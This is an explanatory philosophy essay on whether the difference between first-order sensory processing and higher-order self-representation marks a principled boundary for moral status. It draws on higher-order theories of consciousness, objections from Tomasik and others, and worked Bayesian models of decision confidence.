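# Is there a principled line between first-order sensory processing and higher-order thought for moral status?

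## The question and the ideas it rests on

A being has moral status if its interests count morally in their own right, and not only because the being is useful or dear to someone else. Many philosophers think that only conscious beings have moral status. Some theorists of consciousness also think that a pain or a perception is conscious only if the mind represents itself as having it. Together, these views imply that processing information about the world and the body is not enough for moral status, and that a being must also represent that processing. Whether this is a principled place to draw the line is partly a question for the philosophy of mind and partly one for ethics, and the answer affects which animals, and perhaps which machines, people can wrong.

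### An unnoticed injury

Luke Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, uses an injury of his own to discuss the boundary between first-order sensory processing and higher-order thought. He wrote the report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know which beings merit moral concern. In the version of the story that Brian Tomasik quotes on his website, Reducing Suffering, Muehlhauser sprains his ankle playing football but is so absorbed in chasing the ball that he does not notice for five seconds. Then his absorption breaks and he suddenly feels the pain. He suspects that a video would have shown him favouring the ankle before he felt anything, so his nervous system had presumably already registered the damage and begun to adjust his movements.

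The sprain was bad for the player, but perhaps only because it led to pain and to the disappointment of sitting out the rest of the game. It is harder to say whether the processing in the five seconds before he noticed the injury was itself bad for him. Muehlhauser doubts that it mattered, and he extends the doubt to fish. If an injured fish undergoes only what the player underwent before the pain arrived, Muehlhauser is not sure that he cares. He offers this as a forecast of what he would value if he knew more and had thought longer, not as an argument. But many people share the reaction, so it is worth examining.

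The signals from the ankle were representations in the philosopher's sense, meaning that they carried information about something else, as a picture of a flower does, and could be wrong about it. A first-order representation is about something in the world or the body, such as an edge, a sound or tissue damage. A higher-order representation is about another representation or mental state of the same system. It may represent how strong or reliable that state is, or only that it exists. "My ankle is damaged" expresses a first-order content and "I am in pain" a higher-order one, though neither state need involve language. A representation can be first-order even if it is many processing stages away from the sense organs. The brain may go through many stages between light reaching the retina and recognizing a friend, but the recognition is still first-order because it is about the friend.

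The processing during those five seconds seems to have lacked phenomenal consciousness, the property a state has when there is something it is like to be in it. Muehlhauser defines the term by example, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams have the property. The release of growth hormone lacks it, and so does the brain's reaction to an image that a second image masks before the viewer can see it. Muehlhauser counts the pain he eventually felt as phenomenally conscious and the earlier processing as not, though he allows that some part of his brain may have had a conscious experience of the ankle to which "he" had no access.

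He also distinguishes nociception, the encoding and processing of stimuli that damage the body or threaten to, from pain, by which he means an unpleasant conscious experience. When surgeons operate on the wrist of a patient who is awake under local anaesthetic, the damage detectors in the hand fire intensely, but the patient feels nothing because the anaesthetic stops the signals before they reach the spinal cord. If Muehlhauser is right about the video, the signals from the sprained ankle got further, since they altered how he ran.

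"Unpleasant" describes a state's valence, its positive or negative character. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report that they notice painful stimuli but are not bothered by them. Muehlhauser tentatively guesses that a conscious life without any valence would have no moral value. If so, awareness of a signal from the ankle would not make the signal bad unless it also felt bad.

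The global workspace is a proposed mechanism that makes selected information available to many brain systems at once, so that a person can remember it, talk about it and plan around it. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* calls the theory built on it probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, with higher-order theory among its best-known competitors. A workspace theorist can explain the ankle case without mentioning higher-order representation, by saying that the damage signal stayed in local circuits for five seconds before the brain broadcast it. A higher-order theorist will answer that the player took five seconds to represent himself as being in pain. Both changes plausibly happened at about the same time. The feeling that nothing bad happened before then therefore cannot show which change made the moral difference, and many appeals to such cases overlook this difficulty.

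Reducing Suffering's *Consciousness is a process not a moment* shows the same problem step by step. Tomasik breaks the experience of stepping on a tack into a long numbered series of events in the nerves and brain, and asks at what point "something morally unfortunate" happened. By his reckoning, conscious pain starts at step 14 under global workspace theory. A higher-order theorist has to look instead for thoughts about one's own states in the series.

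### The argument in steps

The reasoning that leads from such cases to a moral boundary runs as follows.

1. Only conscious suffering matters morally. (A weaker version: it matters far more than anything else that goes on in a mind.)
2. A state is conscious only if a higher-order state of the same system represents it.
3. So when a system processes damage to itself and no higher-order state represents that processing, the system is not consciously suffering.
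4. So the processing has no moral weight of its own, or, on the weaker version, very little.
5. So a creature that cannot form higher-order representations cannot suffer in any way that matters, or that matters much.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. They come from different fields, and people can accept either without the other.

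The moral premise is a narrow form of the popular view that moral status requires phenomenal consciousness. In *Non-human moral status*, Joshua Shepherd surveys philosophers' positions on this view and judges that a significant majority of philosophers and bioethicists hold it. Part of the support for it comes from imagining a "zombie", a being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experience. Many people feel that such a being's interests would not count. Those who share this feeling still disagree about what else is needed. Sentientists, for instance, require pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and step 1 follows them in using the word "suffering". Shepherd once defended a consciousness-based view but has since lost some confidence in it. He now takes seriously the possibility that achieving one's goals or caring for others could give a being moral status without any experience.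 Anyone persuaded of that will reject step 1, whatever the truth about higher-order states.

The premise about consciousness is a theory of the mind and contains no ethical claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001) gives its general form: a phenomenally conscious state is one that is, or is disposed to be, the object of a certain sort of higher-order representation. Versions of the theory differ over what sort, and over whether the representation must actually occur. The idea behind the theory, called the transitivity principle, is that a conscious state is a state one is in some way aware of being in. The philosopher David Armstrong gives the example of a driver who "comes to" after miles on the road with his mind elsewhere. He must have been seeing, or he would have crashed, yet he seems not to have been conscious of what he saw. A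 higher-order theorist would say this is because he was not aware of seeing it.

First-order theorists disagree. They hold that a perception is conscious when its fine-grained content is available to the processes that guide thought and action, and that nothing has to represent the perception itself. If they are right, step 2 is false and step 3 does not follow. On this view, some unconscious processing may still lack moral weight, including the processing in the player's first five seconds, but the line would then fall between available and unavailable information, not between first-order processing and higher-order thought.

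### Who falls outside

The more a higher-order representation is taken to require, the more animals the argument excludes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sets a demanding standard. In a passage that Tomasik quotes on Reducing Suffering, he maintains that a pig grunting in satisfaction lacks most of the reflective machinery that would make there be "someone to experience that pleasure". He thinks a large frontal cortex is probably critical, and he compares the pig to a simple artificial neural network whose internal settings change after an error, which nobody supposes can feel the correction. If this standard excludes pigs, it presumably also excludes chickens, fish and insects. The philosopher Peter Carruthers also once used a higher-order theory to deny that non-human animals have conscious states, although he thought their frustrated desires could still matter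 morally.

Requiring self-representation excludes very simple systems, which looks like a strength. Fruit flies, nematode worms and even bacteria have receptors for harmful stimuli. So do many personal computers, on Muehlhauser's deliberately broad definition, because they contain a sensor that detects an overheating processor and switches on a fan. Hardly anyone thinks the computer suffers, and the requirement gives a reason to exclude it. Other views can also exclude it. A workspace theorist can point out that the sensor's reading goes to a fan and not to a wide range of other systems, and a sentientist can deny that overheating feels bad to the computer.

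The same requirement also excludes much that goes on in humans. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of signals that stop a sleeper from lying in a position that would damage a joint, and that the sleeper knows nothing about in the morning. Dennett doubts that these signals matter, since there has to be an enduring, complex subject for them to matter to. That seems easy to accept. Tomasik (2014) also records Yudkowsky's suggestion that people may be conscious only while they are wondering whether they are conscious, in which case the rest of their experience would have no ethical value. Few will accept this, because it would mean that a burn doesn't matter morally if it leaves the victim no attention for introspection. Tomasik mentions a milder possibility, that people notice their own states all the time, unobtrusively and without words. A higher-order theorist who wants ordinary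 human pain to count needs something like this. But the milder the requirement is, the harder it is to be sure that a pig or a trout fails it.

Muehlhauser's own estimates show that one can accept the ankle intuition without excluding fish. He found no existing theory of consciousness satisfying, but concluded by other means that mammals, birds and fishes are more likely than not to be conscious and that insects are unlikely to be, though he called his probabilities "made-up". His remark about fish was conditional, so it leaves open whether a fish's injury is like the first five seconds or like what came after.

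### Self-awareness as a direct ground of moral status

Some people draw a similar line without any theory of what makes a state conscious, because they hold that self-awareness directly raises a being's moral status. Muehlhauser lists self-awareness, rational agency and desires about the future among the sophisticated capacities that philosophers have proposed as criteria for moral status. Shepherd cites the bioethicist Ruth Faden and her colleagues, who hold that an animal has some level of moral status if and only if it is sentient. They think an animal most likely needs some modest sophistication of thought to reach the higher levels, including a capacity for autonomous choice and self-awareness.

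The two views differ over a pig that feels pain but has no awareness of itself as a subject. On the direct view, the pig's pain counts, though the pig ranks below a self-aware animal. On the argument from higher-order theory, the example makes no sense if "awareness of itself" covers every representation of the pig's own states, because without any such representation the pig would feel no pain that could count.

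The ankle example also shows the difference between the two. The player had the capacity for self-awareness throughout the match, so his status as a person did not fall when he stopped attending to his foot. A view about the status of whole beings does not address whether a particular unnoticed process was bad for him. The argument from higher-order theory concerns that question, since it assigns or withholds moral weight state by state.

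The two views are also open to different kinds of objection. An experiment or a better theory could refute step 2 by showing that first-order states are sometimes conscious on their own. That would not affect the claim that self-aware beings have a higher status, which is a moral claim and needs a moral defence. Some writers draw on both views. Dennett uses his demand for an enduring subject to deny weight to particular bodily states, but he writes that the demand applies "whether or not we call them pains or conscious states", so it does not depend on a theory of consciousness.

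### Three requirements for a principled line

Whichever road leads to it, a line between first-order processing and higher-order thought is principled only if it meets three requirements.

**It can be defined without pointing to human peculiarities.** A definition that picks out "the sort of thought people have when they say that something hurts" would automatically put humans on the favoured side. Tomasik raises this problem on Reducing Suffering when he asks why a theorist singles out certain higher-order thoughts and not others, and whether it is only because people can report them in words. He calls such a choice "parochial". A satisfactory definition would name a relation between states that an octopus or a program might or might not have.

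**A principled line must sort cases clearly enough to use**, but it need not be sharp. Muehlhauser expects consciousness to have a fuzzy boundary, as "life" does and "water", which chemists can identify with H2O, does not. Biologists can use a fuzzy concept of life because it separates dogs from rocks and leaves only a few odd things in dispute. A moral line could be similarly useful if evidence could in principle place most animals and systems on one side or the other. It would fail if nearly everything turned out to represent itself a little and no evidence could settle how much self-representation was enough for moral status.

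**Its moral relevance can be explained.** A property can be easy to define and detect but still be morally irrelevant. Muehlhauser points out that people may more readily grant moral status to something with a roughly human face, though few would defend that criterion once they noticed they were using it. A defender of higher-order representation has to explain what changed morally when the player noticed his ankle. If the representation made the pain conscious, it matters because consciousness matters, and it loses that relevance if the higher-order theory of consciousness is false. If it did something else, a defender has to say what, and why a process that was already registering the injury and changing the way he ran deserved no moral concern until another process represented it.

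## How first-order and higher-order representations are defined

Whether a mental state is first-order or higher-order depends only on what the state is about. Discussions of the distinction often confuse this with the number of processing steps between the state and the sense organs, and with the format in which the state carries its content.

### Aboutness, depth and format

Suppose a woman on a railway platform sees her brother in the crowd. This is a much simplified account of what happens.

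1. Cells early in her visual system respond to an edge where skin meets hair.
2. Later stages combine many such edges into a face.
3. Stages later still identify the face as her brother's.
4. Her brain combines the face with the rest of the scene and with her memories, and represents that her brother has arrived early and looks worried.
5. She represents that she is seeing a face.

The summary at step 4 compresses an enormous number of earlier signals and draws on memory and on concepts such as "early", but it is still first-order because it is about her brother and the platform. We can test whether a state is first-order by asking what would make it wrong. The summary is wrong if the man is a stranger, or if he is tired and not worried. Only a fact about her own mind could make step 5 wrong, if we read it as a claim about her own visual experience. Even if the "face" is only a pattern of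 shadows on a coat, she is right that she has an experience as of a face.

A state's order doesn't depend on its depth in processing. The higher-order state comes last in this example, but a higher-order state can also be shallow. A small circuit beside the edge-detecting cells might register only how noisy their signals were. Its state would be higher-order because it would be about a representation, even though the circuit would sit only a step or two from those cells, far shallower than the recognition of a brother.

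Tomasik doubts the boundary partly because the brain's processing stages are hard to rank by depth. On Reducing Suffering, he asks how anyone could define "higher" processing in a brain where later visual stages feed back on earlier ones, and he compares the task to finding the higher-order processing in the World Wide Web. This is a fair objection to ranking brain areas from low to high, but feedback doesn't change what the states are about. If a stage that recognizes faces sharpens an earlier stage's signal about an edge, the sharpened signal is still about an edge.

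A state's format does not determine whether it is first-order or higher-order. People can tell apart many more shades of red than they have concepts for, so philosophers describe the content of colour vision as fine-grained, or "analog", and contrast it with the conceptual content of a thought such as "his scarf is red". Seeing the exact shade of the scarf and thinking that it is red are both first-order. Higher-order states could come in either format, and higher-order theorists disagree about which one consciousness needs. Tomasik suspects that neuroscience will eventually replace the distinction between perceptions and thoughts. He points out that a computer has only data structures and algorithms that transform them, and that fineness of grain comes in degrees. If he is right, disputes about format matter less than the participants think, but a state about a scarf will still differ from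 a state about seeing a scarf.

### What each higher-order theory demands

David Armstrong and William Lycan modelled higher-order representation on perception. On their inner-sense theory, which has its roots in John Locke, the brain scans the outputs of its own senses. A perception of red becomes conscious when this scanning produces a second fine-grained state with the content "seems red". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections. A scanner ought to malfunction sometimes, so that a person would judge "it's red" and also, without any inference, "it seems orange", but this never appears to happen. The scanner would also need to be almost as complex as the visual system to capture that much detail, and critics see no good explanation of why it would have evolved. Lycan has since given up the theory. He now thinks that some kind of attention to a first-order state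 is enough to make it conscious, and he sees little reason to suppose that attention works by representing that state, since an amplifier can boost a signal without carrying any information about it.

In David Rosenthal's theory, the higher-order representation must be an actual thought. Josh Weisberg lists the conditions it must meet in his handbook chapter *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2020). For the sight of a red ball to be conscious, a person must have a thought to the effect that "I, myself, am seeing a red ball". The thought must assert this, since wondering about it would not make the person aware of anything. It must occur at roughly the same time as the seeing and arise without any inference that the person notices. It must also refer to the person and represent the state as a mental one, as seeing rather than hearing. The thought is normally unconscious, which prevents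 an infinite regress in which each thought would need a further conscious thought to make it conscious. It also means the theory does not require introspection, which occurs only when a third-order thought makes the second-order one conscious.

Rosenthal takes higher-order representations to be thoughts rather than perceptions because perceptions have sensory qualities, and nobody who examines an experience of red finds a further layer of higher-order colour. Weisberg notes that the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since Armstrong, Lycan and Rosenthal all define mental states by what they do and what they represent. A more serious difficulty is that Rosenthal seems to need a great many thoughts at once, since someone looking down on a city from a tower appears to be conscious of hundreds of roofs, cars and trees. Weisberg replies that people take in such objects in groups and greatly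 overestimate how much detail they see at any one moment.

In his early work, Carruthers avoided the problem by requiring only that a conscious perception be available to a system capable of higher-order thought. *HOP over FOR, HOT theory* combines this requirement with "consumer semantics", the view that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems can do with it. When a perception of green is available to a system that can think about experiences, the perception comes to represent both green and the experience of green, without a second state. Carruthers holds that every perception is subjective in the modest sense that it presents the world from one angle, and that a conscious perception also presents itself.

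Prosthetic vision makes it easier to accept that what a signal represents can depend on how other systems interpret it. Blind people can wear a device that converts video from a camera into patterns of stimulation on the back or tongue. At first they feel only tickling, but if they control the camera themselves, they eventually experience objects moving in the space in front of them. The stimulation is of the same kind as before, but it now represents something else because the systems that plan and control action have learned to interpret it differently.

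Critics doubt that availability is enough to make a state conscious. Most readers could become aware of the feeling in their big toe if someone mentioned it, and Weisberg asks why that feeling was not already conscious if availability is enough. Carruthers later abandoned higher-order theories and now defends a first-order one.

Rosenthal holds that a higher-order thought makes a first-order state such as seeing conscious, whereas Richard Brown holds that the higher-order state is itself the experience, even though the person is not aware of being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) object that on Brown's view there would be nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. They allow that the disagreement may be partly about words. But it would matter to someone who wanted to know which state to prevent, particularly if a higher-order state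 can occur without the first-order state it represents.

Other theorists hold that the two representations belong to one state. Rocco Gennaro treats a conscious perception as a complex state that includes both the first-order state and the thought about it. Robert Van Gulick holds that a perception becomes conscious when the brain recruits it into a globally integrated state, and that the higher-order content may be implicit in how the perception interacts with other states and with behaviour. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that Gennaro has not explained what binds the parts together. They think that if nothing does, his view is the same as Rosenthal's in different words.

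These theories have very different requirements. A creature with a shallow internal monitor but no concept of seeing would have a fair chance of meeting Van Gulick's requirement and almost no chance of meeting Rosenthal's. "Capable of higher-order representation" therefore does not yet describe a single group of beings.

### The first-order alternative

Fred Dretske and Michael Tye defend first-order theories, on which a perception is conscious if it is available to guide thought and action, whether or not anything represents it. Dretske supports this with an example in which someone looks carefully, in good light, at a pattern of thirteen spots and then at a similar pattern of twelve. She sees every spot in each but may not notice that the patterns differ. Dretske concludes that she consciously saw the thirteenth spot without being aware of the experience of seeing it. Higher-order theorists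 answer that she could be aware of seeing the spot without being aware that it made the difference between the patterns. That seems right, so the example doesn't favor either side.

Carruthers, while he still held his higher-order view, asked first-order theorists why a perception of green should be unconscious when it only guides a hand but conscious when it is available for the thought "that one is green". He granted that guiding movement differs from informing thought, but said this difference doesn't obviously explain why one state has a feel and the other lacks it. He likewise asked Rosenthal why a belief about a perception should give the perception a feel. If Carruthers was right, neither theory explains better than the other why some perceptions have a feel.

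Carruthers's early view and Tye's both make consciousness depend on which systems can use a perception, but they disagree about whether those systems must include one that can think about experiences. Tomasik suspects that there is little real difference between views like these, because both tie consciousness to certain kinds of thoughts about sensory information. The two views differ greatly, however, in what they imply about animals. Carruthers accepted that his theory would restrict consciousness to humans and perhaps the other great apes. A dog that uses what it sees to plan a route to its food could satisfy Tye's condition without having any concept of an experience.

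### The argument from inputs and outputs

Tomasik describes each kind of processing by its function, though he admits his description is oversimplified. In first-order processing, a brain system combines sensory inputs into a higher-level representation, as an artificial neural network might. In higher-order processing, a brain system combines lower-order representations into new "summary information" about what is going on, perhaps drawing on the surroundings, the state of the body, memories and a concept of the self. He argues that, viewed abstractly, both systems combine inputs and produce outputs, and differ only in what those inputs and outputs are. Carl Shulman had made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky, saying he saw no great evidence that the processing that reflects on sensory information differs much in structure from other processing. Tomasik concludes that there is no sharp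 line between the two kinds, and that it would be parochial to give moral weight only to systems with one kind of input, though he probably cares more, per unit of computation, about higher-order processing.

But his second description covers more than higher-order representation. Step 4 on the railway platform fits it well, since the woman's brain combined earlier representations with memory to summarize what was going on, yet that summary was about her brother rather than her own representations. If "higher-order processing" includes every system that summarizes the outputs of other systems, it shades into ordinary perception because it includes much of ordinary perception.

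A defender of the distinction can also accept that first-order and higher-order representations use similar mechanisms. A letter about the weather and a letter about another letter may use the same ink, paper and grammar, but they have different subjects, and different facts would make them false. Similarly, two neural circuits could perform the same type of calculation while one represented a face and the other represented the reliability of a visual signal. Whether a representation is about another representation is a real difference, and it does not depend on anything peculiar to humans.

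Edmund Rolls, whose theory Tomasik discusses, says higher-order thought is useful for correcting plans. Planning often involves a chain of "if ... then" steps, and a thought about the chain can find a weak link and change the plan. Tomasik replies that this too turns inputs into outputs in a complex way. That is true of every process in the brain, so it is too general to show that there are no important differences between them. Tomasik makes his conclusion conditional on caring more about this general property than about particular kinds of algorithm.

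It is harder to say what makes one state about another. The face representation at step 2 varies both with the presence of faces and with the edge signals at step 1 that cause it, so correlation alone cannot show which it represents. One approach, consumer semantics, is to look at how the system uses the state. If the woman's brain uses the face representation to follow or greet people, it is about faces. A state that leads her to distrust what she sees in bad light is more plausibly about her vision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this use in explaining why higher-order thoughts might have evolved. A creature that has them can distinguish how things are from how they seem.

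This test settles many cases but leaves some borderline. An animal that looks twice at dusk may represent its eyesight as unreliable, or it may have learned only that dusk is a time to look twice. Even a concept of seeing can be first-order, because someone might track what others see by checking what lies in line with their eyes. That requires knowing about eyes and objects, but not about experiences.

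The argument from inputs and outputs therefore shows that structure alone gives no reason to value higher-order states above first-order ones, or the reverse. It does not show that the two are the same kind of thing. Tomasik also suggests that people who privilege self-reflection are making a dualist mistake, but that is a separate claim.

### A rock, a brain scan and a cloud

Alvin Goldman raised an objection now called the problem of the rock. A rock does not become conscious when someone thinks about it, so why should a perception? A thought about a rock is first-order, because rocks are not mental states, so the case does not threaten the definition of a higher-order representation. The objection concerns step 2 of the argument from higher-order theory to a moral boundary, the premise that a state is conscious only if a higher-order state represents it. Defenders of that premise have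 to explain why representation should have an effect on mental states that it has on nothing else.

Gennaro replies in *The HOT theory of consciousness* (2005) that the theory explains what makes a *mental* state conscious, and a rock is not a mental state. He suggests that mental states have a certain causal role in an organism, or are certain neural processes. He adds that if the thought and its object must form a single complex state, the object has to be inside the head. Tomasik calls this last point "silliness". He cites a report that some birds have tiny iron spheres inside neurons in their ears, which may help them detect magnetic fields. He says these are in effect miniature rocks and seem to be part of the bird's mental state. He thinks it would make no important difference if the spheres were outside the bird and sent it the same information by radio.

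Tomasik is right that the skull is a poor boundary, because what a part does for the bird matters more than where it is. But his example does not show that a rock can be a mental state. The lens of the eye contributes to seeing without being a perception, and the iron spheres may contribute to the bird's magnetic sense in the same way.

Weisberg and Rosenthal defend the theory differently, by pointing out that the higher-order state ascribes something to oneself. People can represent themselves as seeing or wanting, but it is not clear what it would be to represent oneself as being in a rock state. This defense does not rule out liver states, because a patient with jaundice can truly think "I am metabolizing bilirubin slowly" without the liver state becoming conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that liver states are not connected to the brain in a way that lets them trigger such thoughts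 spontaneously. That is plausible, but it explains why the right kind of thought doesn't occur, whereas Goldman wanted to know why the thought would make a difference if it did. Brown's view avoids this puzzle because it holds that thinking about a perception does not change the perception. But Brown faces a similar puzzle, which is why a representation of a perception is an experience when a representation of a rock is not.

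Tomasik imagines neuroscientists watching detailed images of a fish's brain as it works and thinking about the fish's states. If thoughts about a state make it conscious, someone who denies that fish are conscious should apparently say that the fish, or the fish and the scientists together, became conscious when the scanner was switched on. Tomasik sees no fundamental difference between neurons that signal to one another and a screen that sends light to an observer's eye, because both transmit information.

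A higher-order theorist can reply that Weisberg and Rosenthal's version of the transitivity principle requires a person to be "appropriately aware of oneself as being in that state". The scientists do not ascribe the fish's states to themselves, and being watched does not make the fish ascribe them to itself. Treating the fish and the scientists as one system would meet the requirement only if that system represented itself as being in those states.

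This answer works less well if the scientist watches her own brain, because she then ascribes the states to herself. Weisberg and Rosenthal can still exclude the case, because "appropriately" means that the awareness must seem direct, and she knows that she is reading a screen. But suppose that after years of practice she no longer notices the screen and just finds herself thinking "I am afraid". Rosenthal excludes only inferences that a person is aware of making. He accepts that if someone unconsciously registers the spring in his own step and so comes to think that he is cheerful, that thought makes his cheerfulness conscious. It is hard to see why he should treat the practised scientist differently. Whether her fear is conscious would then depend on whether she still notices that she is reading a screen.

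In his third example, Tomasik claims that no principled boundary separates a person from the outside world. Ordinarily, seeing a cloud is first-order and thinking "I see a cloud" is second-order. But if the cloud counts as part of the person's extended mind, he argues, its movement becomes the first-order process, seeing it becomes second-order, and the thought becomes third-order. Early vision would then be higher-order only because the boundary of the mind had been drawn differently.

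This relabelling doesn't work, because belonging to someone does not turn a cloud into a representation or a mental state. The footballer's ankle was part of him, and the signals about it were still first-order. For seeing the cloud to be higher-order, the cloud itself would have to represent something, and influence is not enough for that. Rain influences a puddle, but the puddle cannot be mistaken about the rain. Tomasik says that whenever one event influences another, someone could call the second a "higher-order thought" about the first. But anyone who counts all influence as representation gives up the concept of representation that first-order theories also need.

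A diary is a better example than a cloud because an entry such as "I was frightened this morning" is about a mental state, and a forgetful person may rely on it as others rely on memory. Higher-order theorists can exclude the diary by requiring a higher-order state to occur at about the same time as the state it represents.

### Conditions in need of a reason

Van Gulick, himself a higher-order theorist, calls this the Extra Conditions Problem. In a passage that Tomasik quotes on Reducing Suffering, he says that theorists add conditions, such as simultaneity and the absence of inference, to exclude obvious counterexamples. The conditions may sort the cases correctly, "but it is not clear why they should matter". If representing a mental state is what makes it conscious, a representation that arrives an hour late or through inference should also make it conscious. Weisberg raises a similar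 worry in discussing the rock. If theorists need something more than representation, that addition may be what really explains consciousness.

On Rosenthal's theory, a patient who infers in psychoanalysis that he is angry does not thereby make his anger conscious. But the brain also draws inferences when it resolves an optical illusion or reads a misspelled word, and Tomasik asks where the boundary lies between these and conscious deduction. Rosenthal can answer that it depends on whether the person is aware of the inference. It is less clear why that awareness should prevent the anger from being conscious.

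Another example is Rolls's requirement that the symbols in higher-order thoughts be grounded in the real world, which he says is meant to exclude a computer on which one program merely checks the operation of another. He argues that reasoning about stimuli must include details, such as how strong a touch was, to be correct. Tomasik grants that grounding helps reasoning to be correct but asks why reasoning should need it to feel like something, which Rolls's argument doesn't explain.

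Weisberg and Rosenthal have a reply to at least some of this. They regard the transitivity principle as a pretheoretical description of what a theory of consciousness has to explain. People already distinguish between someone who feels jealous and someone who has only heard from a trusted friend that he is jealous. The word "appropriately" records that distinction, so theorists did not add it just to handle a counterexample. This is a reasonable way to begin a science of consciousness, just as it is reasonable to prefer a definition of fever that fits what doctors already call fever.

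But it gives less support to a moral boundary. If theorists choose the conditions to match human judgements about which states are conscious, the definition shares whatever is parochial in those judgements. An octopus or a program could have a state that is about another representation. It is a much more specific requirement that the state be about oneself, occur at the right moment and involve no noticeable inference, and theorists drew most of these details from human cases.

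### Implicit higher-order content

Van Gulick's own theory sets fewer conditions because it allows higher-order content to be implicit. An animal could have such content without a concept of experience, as long as its perceptions interacted with its other states and its behaviour in ways that reflect what those perceptions are. He expects some degree of this self-directed content in simple organisms, and even at low levels of organization within complex minds.

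The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Carruthers's worry that implicit content would be everywhere. Mental states never occur alone, so each carries information about others. An animal that drinks implicitly represents that it is thirsty, and one that is afraid implicitly represents that it has registered a danger. If implicit representation is enough for consciousness, every mental state of every creature is conscious, and the theory no longer explains the difference between conscious and unconscious states. Tomasik accepts this consequence, which Carruthers finds absurd. He thinks awareness comes in degrees throughout cognition, and he would give merely implicit representations some moral weight.

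One could try to avoid both positions by distinguishing information from representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree does not use them to track its age. Drinking likewise carries information about thirst that an observer can use, but usually nothing in the animal uses it. A state would then count as an implicit higher-order state only if some system in the animal used it as a guide to the animal's own states and could be misled by it. This would exclude drinking but include the small circuit that registers how noisy a visual signal is, provided that other parts of the brain use its output. It would also exclude much of what Van Gulick hoped to include.

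A low threshold also makes higher-order theories more vulnerable to an objection from the philosopher Georges Rey. If higher-order representation is easy to achieve, it probably also occurs in parts of the human mind that people regard as unconscious. A theorist must then either accept that those parts have their own experiences or add another condition to exclude them. Carruthers could once dismiss the possibility as extremely unlikely because he believed that higher-order thought had evolved only once, somewhere among the great apes and the ancestors of humans. A theorist who finds higher-order content in every thirsty animal cannot give this reply.

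## Computational models of monitoring and confidence

If the difference between first-order and higher-order representation is real, someone who writes an algorithm for a mind should be able to include or omit higher-order states. Psychologists who study confidence have written such algorithms for very small tasks. A reader can work through them by hand and see which quantities are about the world and which are about the system.

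### One sample or two

Suppose a woman watches a faint cloud of dots and has to say whether it is drifting left (A) or right (B). Both directions are equally common. On each trial her visual system receives a single number, x, as evidence. x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is +1 when the dots move left and −1 when they move right. She answers A if x is above zero and B if it is below. She will be right on about 84 per cent of trials, because that is how often x falls on the correct side of zero.

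In a first-order model, x also fixes her confidence. Bayes's rule compares how probable x was under each answer. The height of the bell curve at x is proportional to e^(−(x−1)²/2) for A and to e^(−(x+1)²/2) for B. Dividing one by the other leaves e^(2x), so

P(A | x) = e^(2x) / (e^(2x) + 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

If x is 0.5, she therefore chooses A with a confidence of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. Her confidence can never fall below 0.5, because she would have chosen B if x had made B more probable, so although she can be unsure of her choice, she can't think that she has just made a mistake.

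People often do think this, sometimes while still pressing the wrong key. To allow for it, Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, proposed a second-order model in which confidence depends on a separate sample, y. The part of the system that computes confidence has no direct access to x. It has the woman's answer, an estimate of how reliable her answers are, and y. Suppose the noise in y is independent of the noise in x, she has answered A, and y is −1.

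1. A y of −1 is two standard deviations from the centre of the curve for A and exactly at the centre of the curve for B. The probabilities of getting it are in the ratio e^(−2) to 1, or 0.135 to 1.
2. Her answer is also evidence. She answers A on 84.1 per cent of the trials where A is correct and on 15.9 per cent of those where B is.
3. Multiplying gives 0.841 × 0.135 = 0.114 for A and 0.159 × 1 = 0.159 for B.
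4. Her confidence in A is 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.159), or about 0.42.

She has chosen A, but she now thinks B is more likely. From y alone the probability of A would have been only 0.12, so taking her own answer into account has raised it considerably. With these settings, her confidence in A falls below 0.5 whenever y is below about −0.83, so she would notice roughly 57 per cent of her errors and mistake about 3 per cent of her correct answers for errors.

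A simpler model can also detect errors. Suppose she chose A when x was 0.5, and a further glimpse of the dots then gave −1. The total is −0.5, which the first-order formula converts to a confidence of 0.27 in A. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model. It detects the error by revising its estimate of the dots, without representing the decision, so error detection alone doesn't show that a system monitors itself.

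Confidence usually rises with the strength of the stimulus when people are right and falls with it when they are wrong, and all three models also predict this well-known pattern. They disagree about whether making a choice itself affects confidence. In the second-order model it does, because the choice carries information about x that y lacks. This model therefore predicts that people who choose before rating their confidence will be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than people who rate first, and will be less confident overall. Siedlecka and colleagues tested both orders with anagrams. Fleming and Daw report that the people who chose first were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but that the drop in overall confidence was not statistically significant. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of the brain's motor-planning areas changed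 people's confidence without changing their accuracy, which also suggests that information about one's own actions affects confidence.

This evidence favours the second-order model but is not conclusive. Kvam and colleagues also found that choosing made confidence more accurate, but they proposed that choosing interfered with the evidence people were still gathering. Fleming and Daw claim only that some confidence reports fit the second-order model.

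### What the numbers are about

The figure of 0.84 in the second-order calculation describes the woman herself. We can see this by asking what would make it wrong, as the previous section suggested. If she were tired and the noise in x had doubled, she would answer A on only 69 per cent of A trials, and the correct confidence in the example would be 0.23. A system that still used 0.84 would report 0.42 and be overconfident because it was mistaken about its own reliability, even if it had made no mistake about the dots.

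In the first-order model, by contrast, the 0.73 could be the probability that the dots are moving left or the probability that her choice is correct. The two are always equal, so nothing in the algorithm makes the number about her choice rather than about the dots.

Fleming and Daw introduce their model with two people, one who makes a decision and another who watches and rates it. They describe judging one's own decision as computationally equivalent to judging someone else's. If the woman rated a stranger's answer, the arithmetic could stay the same, but the 0.84 would be about the stranger and so would not be a higher-order representation in her. The distinction therefore still holds when the model is written as an algorithm, but a reader would need to know which system the variables describe, as well as the equations, to find it.

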